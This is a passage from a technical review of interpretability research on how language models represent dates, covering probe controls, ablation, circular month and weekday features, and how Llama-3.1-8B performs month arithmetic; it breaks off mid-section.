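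*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising the labels increases the number of bits, so there is less need to tune the probe until it becomes selective.

A control can also target one confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will correct the model's answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes on the main layers scored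 higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B (the score runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5). A probe for dates in a chronicle needs the same control, because later dates appear later in the text.

### Decodable but unused

Even if a probe passes all these tests, and training has put the date into the activations, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with grammatical tense. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks could tell past from present 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93% on the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%.

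Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. But they were still about equal, so whether a network needed tense for its task made no visible difference.

In one experiment, small networks learned an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. Half of the strings also contained the letter c at a random place, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it had nothing to do with the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this useless information, which is a reason for caution with large language models, whose hidden layers are much larger. The argument applies only partly, because these networks were trained for one narrow task. A language model learns to predict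 all sorts of text, and dates help with some of it, but it may not use the date in the particular answer under study.

Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. There are exceptions, though. In some vision models, activations influenced a count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them.

The obvious remedy is ablation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase the direction of a linear probe with weights w from every activation h:

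h_new = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Then they fit a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
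|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase quite well, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. Named entities are the easiest property to decode, yet they matter far less than part of speech. The last column is essential because removing 585 random directions already lowers word prediction accuracy to 56.47%, so only the further drop can be attributed to removing part of speech. For grammatical dependency, the deletion removed nearly the whole 768-entry vector, so there isn't much left to compare.

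Fadnavis and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. It answered 42% correctly. Deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. They then used a version of distributed alignment search to find another subspace, with four dimensions, and deleting it reduced accuracy to zero. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

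The result from Fadnavis and colleagues shows that the model doesn't need the two directions that the probe reads, but it leaves open whether the model uses the date. Twelve independent month vectors span twelve dimensions, so deleting two leaves at least ten, and the months are still distinct in those. The model may read the month from there. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried repeated deletion, as in Elazar and colleagues, but they removed only four directions, so the model could still read the month from the rest.

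The destructive subspace is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the search selected it for the damage that deleting it causes. After the deletion, the model's answers no longer began with a number, so the deletion may have removed information about what kind of answer was needed. Features aligned with the subspace at that layer respond to forms of "to be", which fits this explanation. But the deletion did not impair simple addition or counting, so the damage is at least partly specific to the date questions.

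The angle between the two subspaces, about 88°, doesn't mean much either, because two random planes in 2,304 dimensions have an expected angle of about arccos √(2/2304), or 88.3°.

In other experiments, models do seem to use the decoded information. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found subspaces that encode numerical attributes such as birth years. Changing the activations there changed the model's answers to questions like whether Cristiano was born before Messi. This bears on Ernest Davis's question of whether models draw inferences from the dates that a probe finds. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Shape Happens*, added noise to subspaces that hold dates and times, and accuracy on a reasoning task fell from 81% to 45%. Noise in random subspaces changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But researchers have also found timers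 inside models that they could decode but not steer, so whether a model uses decodable information needs to be tested case by case.

### Tokenisation or the line of years?

Another test is to compare many models and check whether those with dates that are easier for a probe to read from their activations also reason better about time. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compare two possible explanations for models' failures, that dates are less readable in their activations and that the tokenizer splits dates into awkward pieces.

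They took 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Each question appears with four date formats per language, including Islamic and Chinese lunar dates, which makes 15,000 questions. To measure fragmentation they used a score

F = 0.2·S + 0.2·D + 0.1·N + 0.5·θ

where S is 1 if the tokenizer splits a unit such as the year, D is 1 if it loses a separator, N measures the extra tokens and θ is the distance from an ideal split. They fitted the weights to human ratings of how badly a split breaks up a date. The tokenizer of Gemma 3, for example, cuts the Hausa month "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba", and the full date scores 0.78. The score has its oddities, as the English "10 October 2034" gets 0.75 with its month intact.

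To examine the rival explanation, the researchers averaged each model's activations for every year from 1990 to 2024 and fitted a linear probe to these averages. They called the probe's R² "temporal linearity" and also computed it for months and days.

Which explanation fits better depends on the language. Across models, fragmentation correlates with accuracy on date arithmetic at −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Linearity shows roughly the opposite pattern. Its correlation with overall accuracy is 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. A regression over 285,000 answers from 19 models gives a similar result. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation has a coefficient of −0.126 per standard deviation. In the other three languages, linearity has one of 0.087, and fragmentation has almost no effect. Bhatia and colleagues suggest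 that models see enough English, German and Chinese dates in training to reassemble the pieces.

The finding about fragmentation is plausible, though it rests on two languages. The linearity result is harder to interpret. As with the twelve months, a linear probe can fit any labels to 35 averaged activations with thousands of entries each. The paper describes neither held-out years nor an untrained baseline, so a high R² might partly reflect how the model's tokenizer treats years. The sample is also smaller than the 285,000 answers suggest, because each linearity value describes one model in one language, and 19 models in five languages give about 95 values. Better training might also make a model's activations more linear and its answers better.

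The accuracy figures also show signs of noise. Qwen 3 14B averages 16.8%, far below the 41.5% of Qwen 3 4B, and the results table gives OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B identical scores in all five languages, which looks like a copying error. Bhatia and colleagues call the analysis correlational. A stronger test would be to delete the year direction in one model, or change how that model tokenises dates, and see whether its answers get worse.

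### A checklist for time probes

- Were the test *values* new, or only the sentences around them? If every month or year also occurs in training, recognising the token may be enough. Check for shared pieces such as "19" as well.
- What does the same probe score on the same architecture with random weights? Compare the unexplained shares, since 0.956 and 0.998 look closer than they are.
- What would a crude predictor get, such as one that knows only the month, the century or the words in a name?
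- If there is a control task, what received the random labels? Labels per month and labels per date can give opposite verdicts.
- Could the probe be reading another kind of time, such as position in the text?
- If someone deleted the information, could a new probe still find it afterwards? And how much damage did an equally large random deletion do?
- When performance collapsed, did the model give wrong dates, or did it stop giving dates at all?

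## What shape do years, months and weekdays take in the activations, and why?

Weekdays and months lie roughly on circles in the activations of several language models, and the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve with two ends. Researchers found these shapes with a method that uses no labels. A linear probe would not have revealed them, because it is trained to predict only the label a researcher supplies. The best explanation so far is that the shapes come from text statistics, mainly how often words for nearby times appear together.

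### Finding circles without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, the dictionary. It computes a strength for every dictionary vector, sets negative strengths to zero (an operation known as ReLU) and adds up the vectors in proportion to what remains. Training minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths)

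over many activations x. The matrix E computes the strengths, and the columns of D are the dictionary vectors. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many vectors. Ideally each dictionary vector ends up matching one recognisable feature of the text.

Circles don't fit this scheme well. Two perpendicular axes can describe any point on a circle, but almost every point needs both, which the penalty discourages. Learning many vectors spaced around the circle and using whichever is closest incurs a smaller penalty, so a circle should appear as a group of dictionary vectors that point in similar directions.

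Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such groups in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They grouped the dictionary vectors by the angles between them, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They viewed the results using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2, they found one group each for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, all arranged in order around a ring. In Mistral, they found groups for weekdays and months.

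The rings usually appear in the second and third components. Their radius changes with the first component, which measures how strongly the whole group responds, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

### When is a circle a single feature?

Any two features span a plane, so a two-dimensional picture alone does not show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, in one of these ways:

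- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them b is always zero. If every dog breed had its own axis, a poodle would have a value of zero on all the others.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The separability index measures how much knowing a narrows down b, using the rotation that makes this amount smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any one straight line. A single two-dimensional feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

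An ideal weekday ring does well on both. If one coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence. A straight line can pass through at most two of seven points on a circle, so the band would contain at most 2/7 of the data if all days were equally common.

Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on the two scores combined. Combining the scores differently put the months 105th. The calendar groups therefore tend to score well, but so do other groups, and Engels and colleagues aren't sure why they found so few other interpretable ones. The definition is also purely statistical, so meeting it doesn't show whether the model calculates with the circle. They tested that separately by intervening on the circle.

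The circles contradict the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with a looser version in which a feature can occupy a small subspace, since a circle fits in a plane.

To test whether positions between the seven weekday points on the circle mean anything, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday. This suggests that the circle can also represent times between those points, though the evidence is a plot rather than a measured score.

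### The twentieth century as a curve

A closed ring would be odd for years, because 1999 is not next to 1900. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and found an open curve that bends through space. The weekday and month rings in Mistral also weave up and down through the third dimension.

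They claim that the curve for years is a stretched and bent timeline, with each year at one place on the curve and the years in order along it. To test this, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance along these links from the average activation for 1900. They didn't use straight-line distance because a bend may bring distant years close together. Ranking the points by distance along the links gave a Kendall's τ of 0.97, so about 98% of pairs were in the right order. The result applies only to the part of the activation that the autoencoder had already isolated as being about years.

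Recent years are spaced farther apart along the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues fit these distances much better with log(2019 − year) than with plain calendar years, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances on the log scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are log(29/20) ≈ 0.37 apart, while 1900 and 1909 are only log(119/110) ≈ 0.08 apart. But they tried this scale after the plain calendar had failed, and they report no other reference years, so the fit is better evidence that early years are compressed than that 2019 is special.

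### Why months would form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. They define a matrix with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

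An entry of M is positive if its two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Methods for learning static word vectors, such as word2vec, choose vectors whose dot products approximately match the entries of M. Each word's coordinates in the solution are its entries in the leading eigenvectors of M, the patterns that M rescales without changing their shape. Each entry is multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

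Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same entry as November and January. As an example, let it be 1 for a month with itself and halve with every month of distance. The row for January is then

1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

Each row after the first is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

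Number the months from 0 to 11 and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2πj/12), which completes one cycle a year. If c(d) is the entry for months d apart, the result for month j is

Σ c(d) cos(2π(j + d)/12)

where d runs from −5 to 6. Expanding the cosine gives a cosine part and a sine part. The sine parts for d and −d cancel, and the one for d = 6 is zero, which leaves

[Σ c(d) cos(2πd/12)] × cos(2πj/12)

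This is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue, and for waves with more cycles a year. In the example, the eigenvalues for 1 to 6 cycles are 1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.33. (The pattern with zero cycles has a larger eigenvalue, but it is the same for every month and disappears when we subtract the average.)

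The leading pair therefore puts month j at

√(2/12) × √1.98 × (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

This is a circle of radius 0.575, with January at (0.575, 0), April at (0, 0.575), July at (−0.575, 0) and October at (0, −0.575). The next pair goes round twice a year with a radius of 0.405. It bends the circle out of its plane into the rim of a saddle, which explains the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw.

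Real text comes close to the assumption. In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for pairs of months depend mostly on the interval between the months and fall off roughly exponentially. Word vectors computed from these statistics and the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts like "The month of the year is March" both form the predicted circle. "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the prompt largely removes the ambiguity, so "May" moves closer to its place on the circle.

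### Why years don't close up

The entries for years may still depend only on the interval between them, but the list of years has two ends, so the rows no longer wrap around and the first and last years have close neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for entries that decay exponentially with the interval. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles.

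For example, if we rescale the years to run from −1 to 1 and the entries shrink by a factor of e over half that range, the slowest wave is sin(kx) with tan k = −k. This gives k ≈ 2.03, so the wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last. The next slowest wave completes about 1.05 cycles. Plotting these two waves against each other gives a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

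The word vectors from Wikipedia follow such curves, with kinks at the years of the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the huge number of articles about the wars, which break the rule that only the interval between years matters. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the shape is distorted at the same years as the statistics. The theory doesn't cover another pattern in Gemma's activations, in which years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other because the tokenizer splits them into digits.

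The uneven spacing of years in GPT-2 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If only the interval d between two years mattered, the squared distance between their vectors would be 2(c(0) − c(d)), the same for 1900 and 1909 as for 1990 and 1999. Modell and colleagues' logarithmic scale makes the second distance nearly five times the first. Recent years may appear in different patterns in GPT-2's training text, or GPT-2 may add structure beyond pair counts. The two papers' results don't show which explanation is right, because they come from different models.

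### Removing the evidence that months belong together

If the circle came only from months appearing near each other, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe a test that removes every sentence in which two months occur together. In the calculation, they instead set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes all 144 month-month entries of M zero. This changes less than deleting the sentences would, because the counts between months and other words stay the same.

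With 1,000-dimensional word vectors, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the entries the test had erased.

The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January share many such neighbours, so their vectors end up close together. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions, one per word, could still reproduce the zeros exactly, but vectors with only 1,000 can capture just the strongest patterns in the matrix. The seasons affect thousands of words, so changing 144 entries barely alters those patterns. Even the twelve months plus ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

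This is convincing for word vectors. For language models, the only evidence is that their activations have similar shapes, because Karkada and colleagues didn't train a transformer on altered text. Still, it gives some support to Marcus and Barenholtz's point about word associations. Such associations are enough to produce a circle of months, so finding one is not evidence that a model can calculate with dates.

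### Why a straight-line probe can read a curve

A linear probe can read years from points on a curve, as long as the years increase steadily along some direction. Suppose a model represents a date z as the point (z, z², z³), which lies on a curve. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) reads z perfectly. Modell and colleagues suggest that the curvature is useful because other weights can read other functions of z, such as z², from the same points.

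In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the curves are made of waves, which a probe has to combine to approximate a straight line. In the example for years, the slowest wave alone gives an R² of about 0.95, even though the years lie on a horseshoe-shaped curve.

Months are harder to probe if the label is the month's number, because that number jumps from 12 back to 1. A probe on an ideal circle reaches an R² of only 0.63. Adding the waves with two cycles a year raises it to 0.79, adding those with three raises it to 0.88, and using all the waves gives 1. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the unexplained share of the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe uses. This fits the lower R² that Gurnee and Tegmark got when they restricted their probes to a few directions.

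Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each probe to 60 of those years. The error on these 60 years fell as predicted and reached zero once the probe had 60 components. At that point the probe could fit any labels, and its error on the other years rose sharply. A suitable penalty on large weights removed this rise.

### Do models compress years far from the present?

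*The Other Mind* studied the spacing of years through models' answers. The researchers asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance and compared it with three candidates:

- Logarithmic distance, |log i − log j|, treats the years as ordinary numbers.
- Spelling distance counts the digits one has to insert, delete or replace. It is 1 for 1899 and 1999 but 4 for 1999 and 2000.
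- Reference-point distance measures from 2025. For two years on the same side it is |log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||, and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. It is 0.69 for 2015 and 2020, but only 0.02 for 1815 and 1820.

The most persuasive result comes from changing "year" to "number" in the prompt while keeping the digits. This is how well each distance explains the ratings of Llama-3.1-70B, measured by R²:

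| Word in the prompt | Logarithmic | Spelling | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.708 | 0.359 | 0.492 |
| Year | 0.490 | 0.439 | 0.582 |

So the model treats the digits differently when they stand for a year. The paper claims that the reference-point distance fits best in most models, but its results show this for only six of the twelve, often by small margins. For the two smallest Llama models, none of the distances explained anything. GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers also fit the reference-point distance best, so a good fit isn't specific to time.

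The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025 because they thought a fitted value would mix time with other properties of the digits. They also looked for the point where each model rated neighbouring years as least similar. This point was fairly clear in five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These models seem to distinguish years best in the recent past, though the exact year varies between them.

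The paper then trained linear probes to predict the three distances from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic distance was readable in early layers, then faded in later layers as the reference-point distance became more readable. In the larger Llama models, the reference-point distance became as readable as the logarithmic one only in the final layers. The paper interprets this as a model first processing a year as a number and then building a sense of time. But the model gives its rating right after the last token, and that rating correlates with the reference-point distance, so a probe in a late layer may partly be reading the upcoming answer.

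The paper also identified MLP neurons that respond more to digits labelled "Year" than to the same digits labelled "Number". In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, their activity for past years followed the logarithm of the distance from 2025 (R² = 0.756). No one intervened on these neurons, so we don't know whether they affect the ratings.

The compression may well come from the training text, since people have written many specific things about 1995, fewer about 1595 and almost nothing about 2400. In three commercial and open embedding models, the reference-point distance explained 52% to 64% of the variation in similarity between years, although spelling explained slightly more in one of them. This result and the GPT-2 curve make it likely that models compress distant years, but the exact reference year remains uncertain.

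### Do other ordered quantities form curves?

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studies ordered quantities other than dates in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for every value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation between the averages.

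Bracket depth and table columns needed only one component in the middle and later layers. Indentation needed two or three, and table rows needed one to four, depending on the model. Order of magnitude needed four or five and showed no clear progression, although probes predicted it with a best test R² of 0.54 to 0.69. A linear probe can therefore predict a quantity even when its activations don't form an orderly curve.

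Bassi and Tomar suggest that models form clean curves when the token itself reveals the value, and messier shapes when they have to combine information from elsewhere. The evidence is uneven. For bracket depth, the probes scored at least 99% on training data but only 53% to 57% on test data. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while depth 0 stands apart. A single outlier like this can put most of the variation into one component even when the values form no ordered curve. Table columns are a better example because probes identified them with at least 98% accuracy on test data.

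They also replaced the three main directions with those from a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 92% to 18%, whereas replacing random directions had almost no effect. The test locates the information the probe uses, but they did not check whether the replacement changed the models' output.

If their suggestion is right, months and weekdays should have especially clean shapes, because the word names the value. Years that the model has to recall from a name, such as the year of Cleopatra's death, should have a messier shape. Modell's later results give some reason to doubt this, because the release years of songs, films and books in Llama-2 also seem to form a curve, even though titles rarely contain the year.

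## Does the model calculate dates with those shapes?

Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that researchers have examined closely, mostly does not calculate dates with those shapes. To find the month six months after August, it seems to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February. The circle of months represents the month named in the question before the addition and the answer afterwards.

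### Two ways to get from August to February

Put January at 0° on the circle and give each month 30°, so that August is at 210°. Six months are half a turn, or 180°. That leads to 390°, which is the same place as 30°, and February is at 30°. A network could do this without counting past twelve, because adding two angles a and b only takes multiplications and additions of their coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

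sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

August has the coordinates (−0.87, −0.5) and half a turn has (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is February.

The other algorithm treats August as 8, adds 6 and gets 14. It then needs another step to turn 14 into February, either by subtracting 12 or by looking it up.

Rotation was a reasonable guess. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) points out that small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which sums start again after a fixed number as on a clock, do work with circles. But both algorithms give the right answer, so we can only tell which one a model uses by looking at where they differ. Rotation never produces the number 14, for instance, and it gives no reason why "six months after August" should be harder than "three months after January", because a circle has no first month.

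### Moving the starting month around the circle

Engels and colleagues, who found the circles with sparse autoencoders, also tested whether models use them. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle. They counted the highest-scoring day or month name as the model's answer. Mistral answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

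The researchers intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They first fitted a probe that reads a position on the circle from the five directions in which the activations vary most. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set that position to Thursday's and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that only the circle could carry information about the day at that token. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the scores of the original answer and the answer that would be right for Thursday.

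In the early layers, this worked almost as well as swapping in the whole activation from a Thursday prompt, particularly for weekdays. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.58 on the model's logarithmic scale, which makes it about 13 times as probable. With the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without labels, the lead was 2.01, or about 7 times as probable. These figures compare the new answer only with the old one, so they don't show how often the new answer was the model's most probable answer overall.

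They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that the models get the starting month from the circle, but it doesn't show that they rotate anything. A model could instead read August off the circle, convert it to 8 and add 6. Moving August to October would change the answer from February to April either way.

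### Finding the sum inside the model

Feucht and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two algorithms predict different outputs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles, as well as ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

The model's errors were a first but weak hint that it does not calculate months by rotation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% above that. If the model used rotation, its accuracy should not depend on where the year begins. However, in the experiment of Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 month questions pass the end of the year, and Llama 3 8B missed only one of them. The difficulty may depend on the wording, the scoring or the version of the model.

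To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that learns which part of an activation to swap. The interval reaches the last token of the question at around layer 15, and the starting month follows. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace that encodes the starting month gave the expected answer 93% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the month had a success rate about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer itself worked 85% of the time. So the MLP of layer 18 seems to combine the month and the interval.

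They then swapped this answer subspace between different kinds of question:

- From a sum to a month question. They copied the subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". For sums up to 24, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly by itself.
- From a month question to a sum. They copied the subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered "14". This worked in over 60% of cases, if we include those where the answer was too high by exactly 100, such as 114.

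If the model had rotated August to February, there would have been no 14 to pass on. Some questions whose answer was March also produced 3 and others 15, depending on the sum. On the month questions that the model got wrong, the swap still produced the right sum in 63% of interventions. For example, the model failed on "twenty months after October", but the swap produced 30. In these cases the model can add but fails to convert the sum to a month, here 30 to June.

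### Numbers on several circles

The sum itself also has a circular form. A Fourier feature with period T places a number n at the angle 360° × n/T. One such feature can't identify a number, but several together can:

| Period | Angle of 14 | Other numbers at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | every even number |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24, … |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 252° | 34, 54, 74, … |
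| 100 | 50.4° | 114, 214, … |

A period of 100 would be enough to separate all the numbers up to 100, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart. The shorter periods put neighbouring numbers further apart. With a period of 2, for instance, 13 and 14 are on opposite sides of the circle.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums, for every period up to 150. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out, and 50 and 100 did so less sharply. These periods all suit a decimal number system. The same probes found circles with the same periods in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. This could explain the answers that were too high by 100, if the model never fills in the hundreds digit for dates because the sums are so small.

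They also steered the model with these probes, for example by setting the sum to 6 to make it answer "June". This worked on average, but they had to make the features ten times as strong as normal, and the steering largely failed for "three months after January". The swaps between sums and months are better evidence because they use activations that the model produced.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Next they looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the answer subspace for addition. They projected each neuron's output vector onto this subspace and kept those whose projection was more than 0.4 times the vector's length. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The table gives accuracy in per cent for intervals of up to one cycle.

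| Task | Intact model | These 28 set to zero | All others in this MLP set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

In the fourth column, which is a control, deleting nearly the whole MLP does far less damage than deleting these 28 neurons, so disturbing the layer doesn't by itself explain the damage. But even without these neurons, the model still does much better than guessing, so other components can partly replace them.

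In Llama, the value of an MLP neuron is the product of two factors, each computed differently from the incoming activation. For the hours task, Feucht and colleagues report that in 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the interval. The neurons also fall into groups by period, and the outputs within each group add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum for that period.

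This looks much like rotation after all, but on different circles. On the circle with period 10, August is 8 and sits at 288°, and six sits at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the angle of 14. The formulas for adding angles multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, and a neuron with two separate factors can compute such products. Feucht and colleagues only suggest that the two factors help in this way, so the exact formula is still a guess.

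The results are least clear for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from weekday questions into sums, the outputs were too high by 4, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. These two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and features with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 10 from 0. But they chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

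### Do the two experiments contradict each other?

The results don't, because they concern different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the starting day or month, in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token of the question from the middle layers onwards, after attention heads had copied the month there. A consistent account would be:

1. At "August", the model stores the month as a position on the circle of months.
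2. Attention heads copy the interval and the month to the last token.
3. The MLP of layer 18 adds them as numbers and gets 14.
4. Later layers convert 14 into February, and a circle of months appears again.

At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could reliably read the answer's position on its own circle only in layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18. This is weak evidence on its own, because they searched only the five directions with the most variation. A circle can be present but hard to see. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found a clear circle for the answer in layer 25, but only after subtracting everything that the starting day or the interval could explain separately. The main evidence comes from the swaps between months and sums.

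Engels and colleagues call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, and the later paper does contradict that stronger reading of their results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle of months seems to represent the input and the output, while the addition uses decimal circles. Nobody has repeated the swaps in Mistral or Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work the same way. They didn't test subtraction ("four months before July") or questions about the interval between two months.

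### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model used the weekday circle as a dial, the positions between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that the model instead has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

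Researchers averaged the activations for each weekday over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, they then moved the activation at the weekday along this curve in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, in a staircase pattern.

To measure this more locally, they computed the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the activation at layer 28 (read at the end of the sentence) with respect to the activation at layer 2. The entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which entry i of the later activation changes when one changes entry j of the earlier one. The overall sensitivity is

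‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

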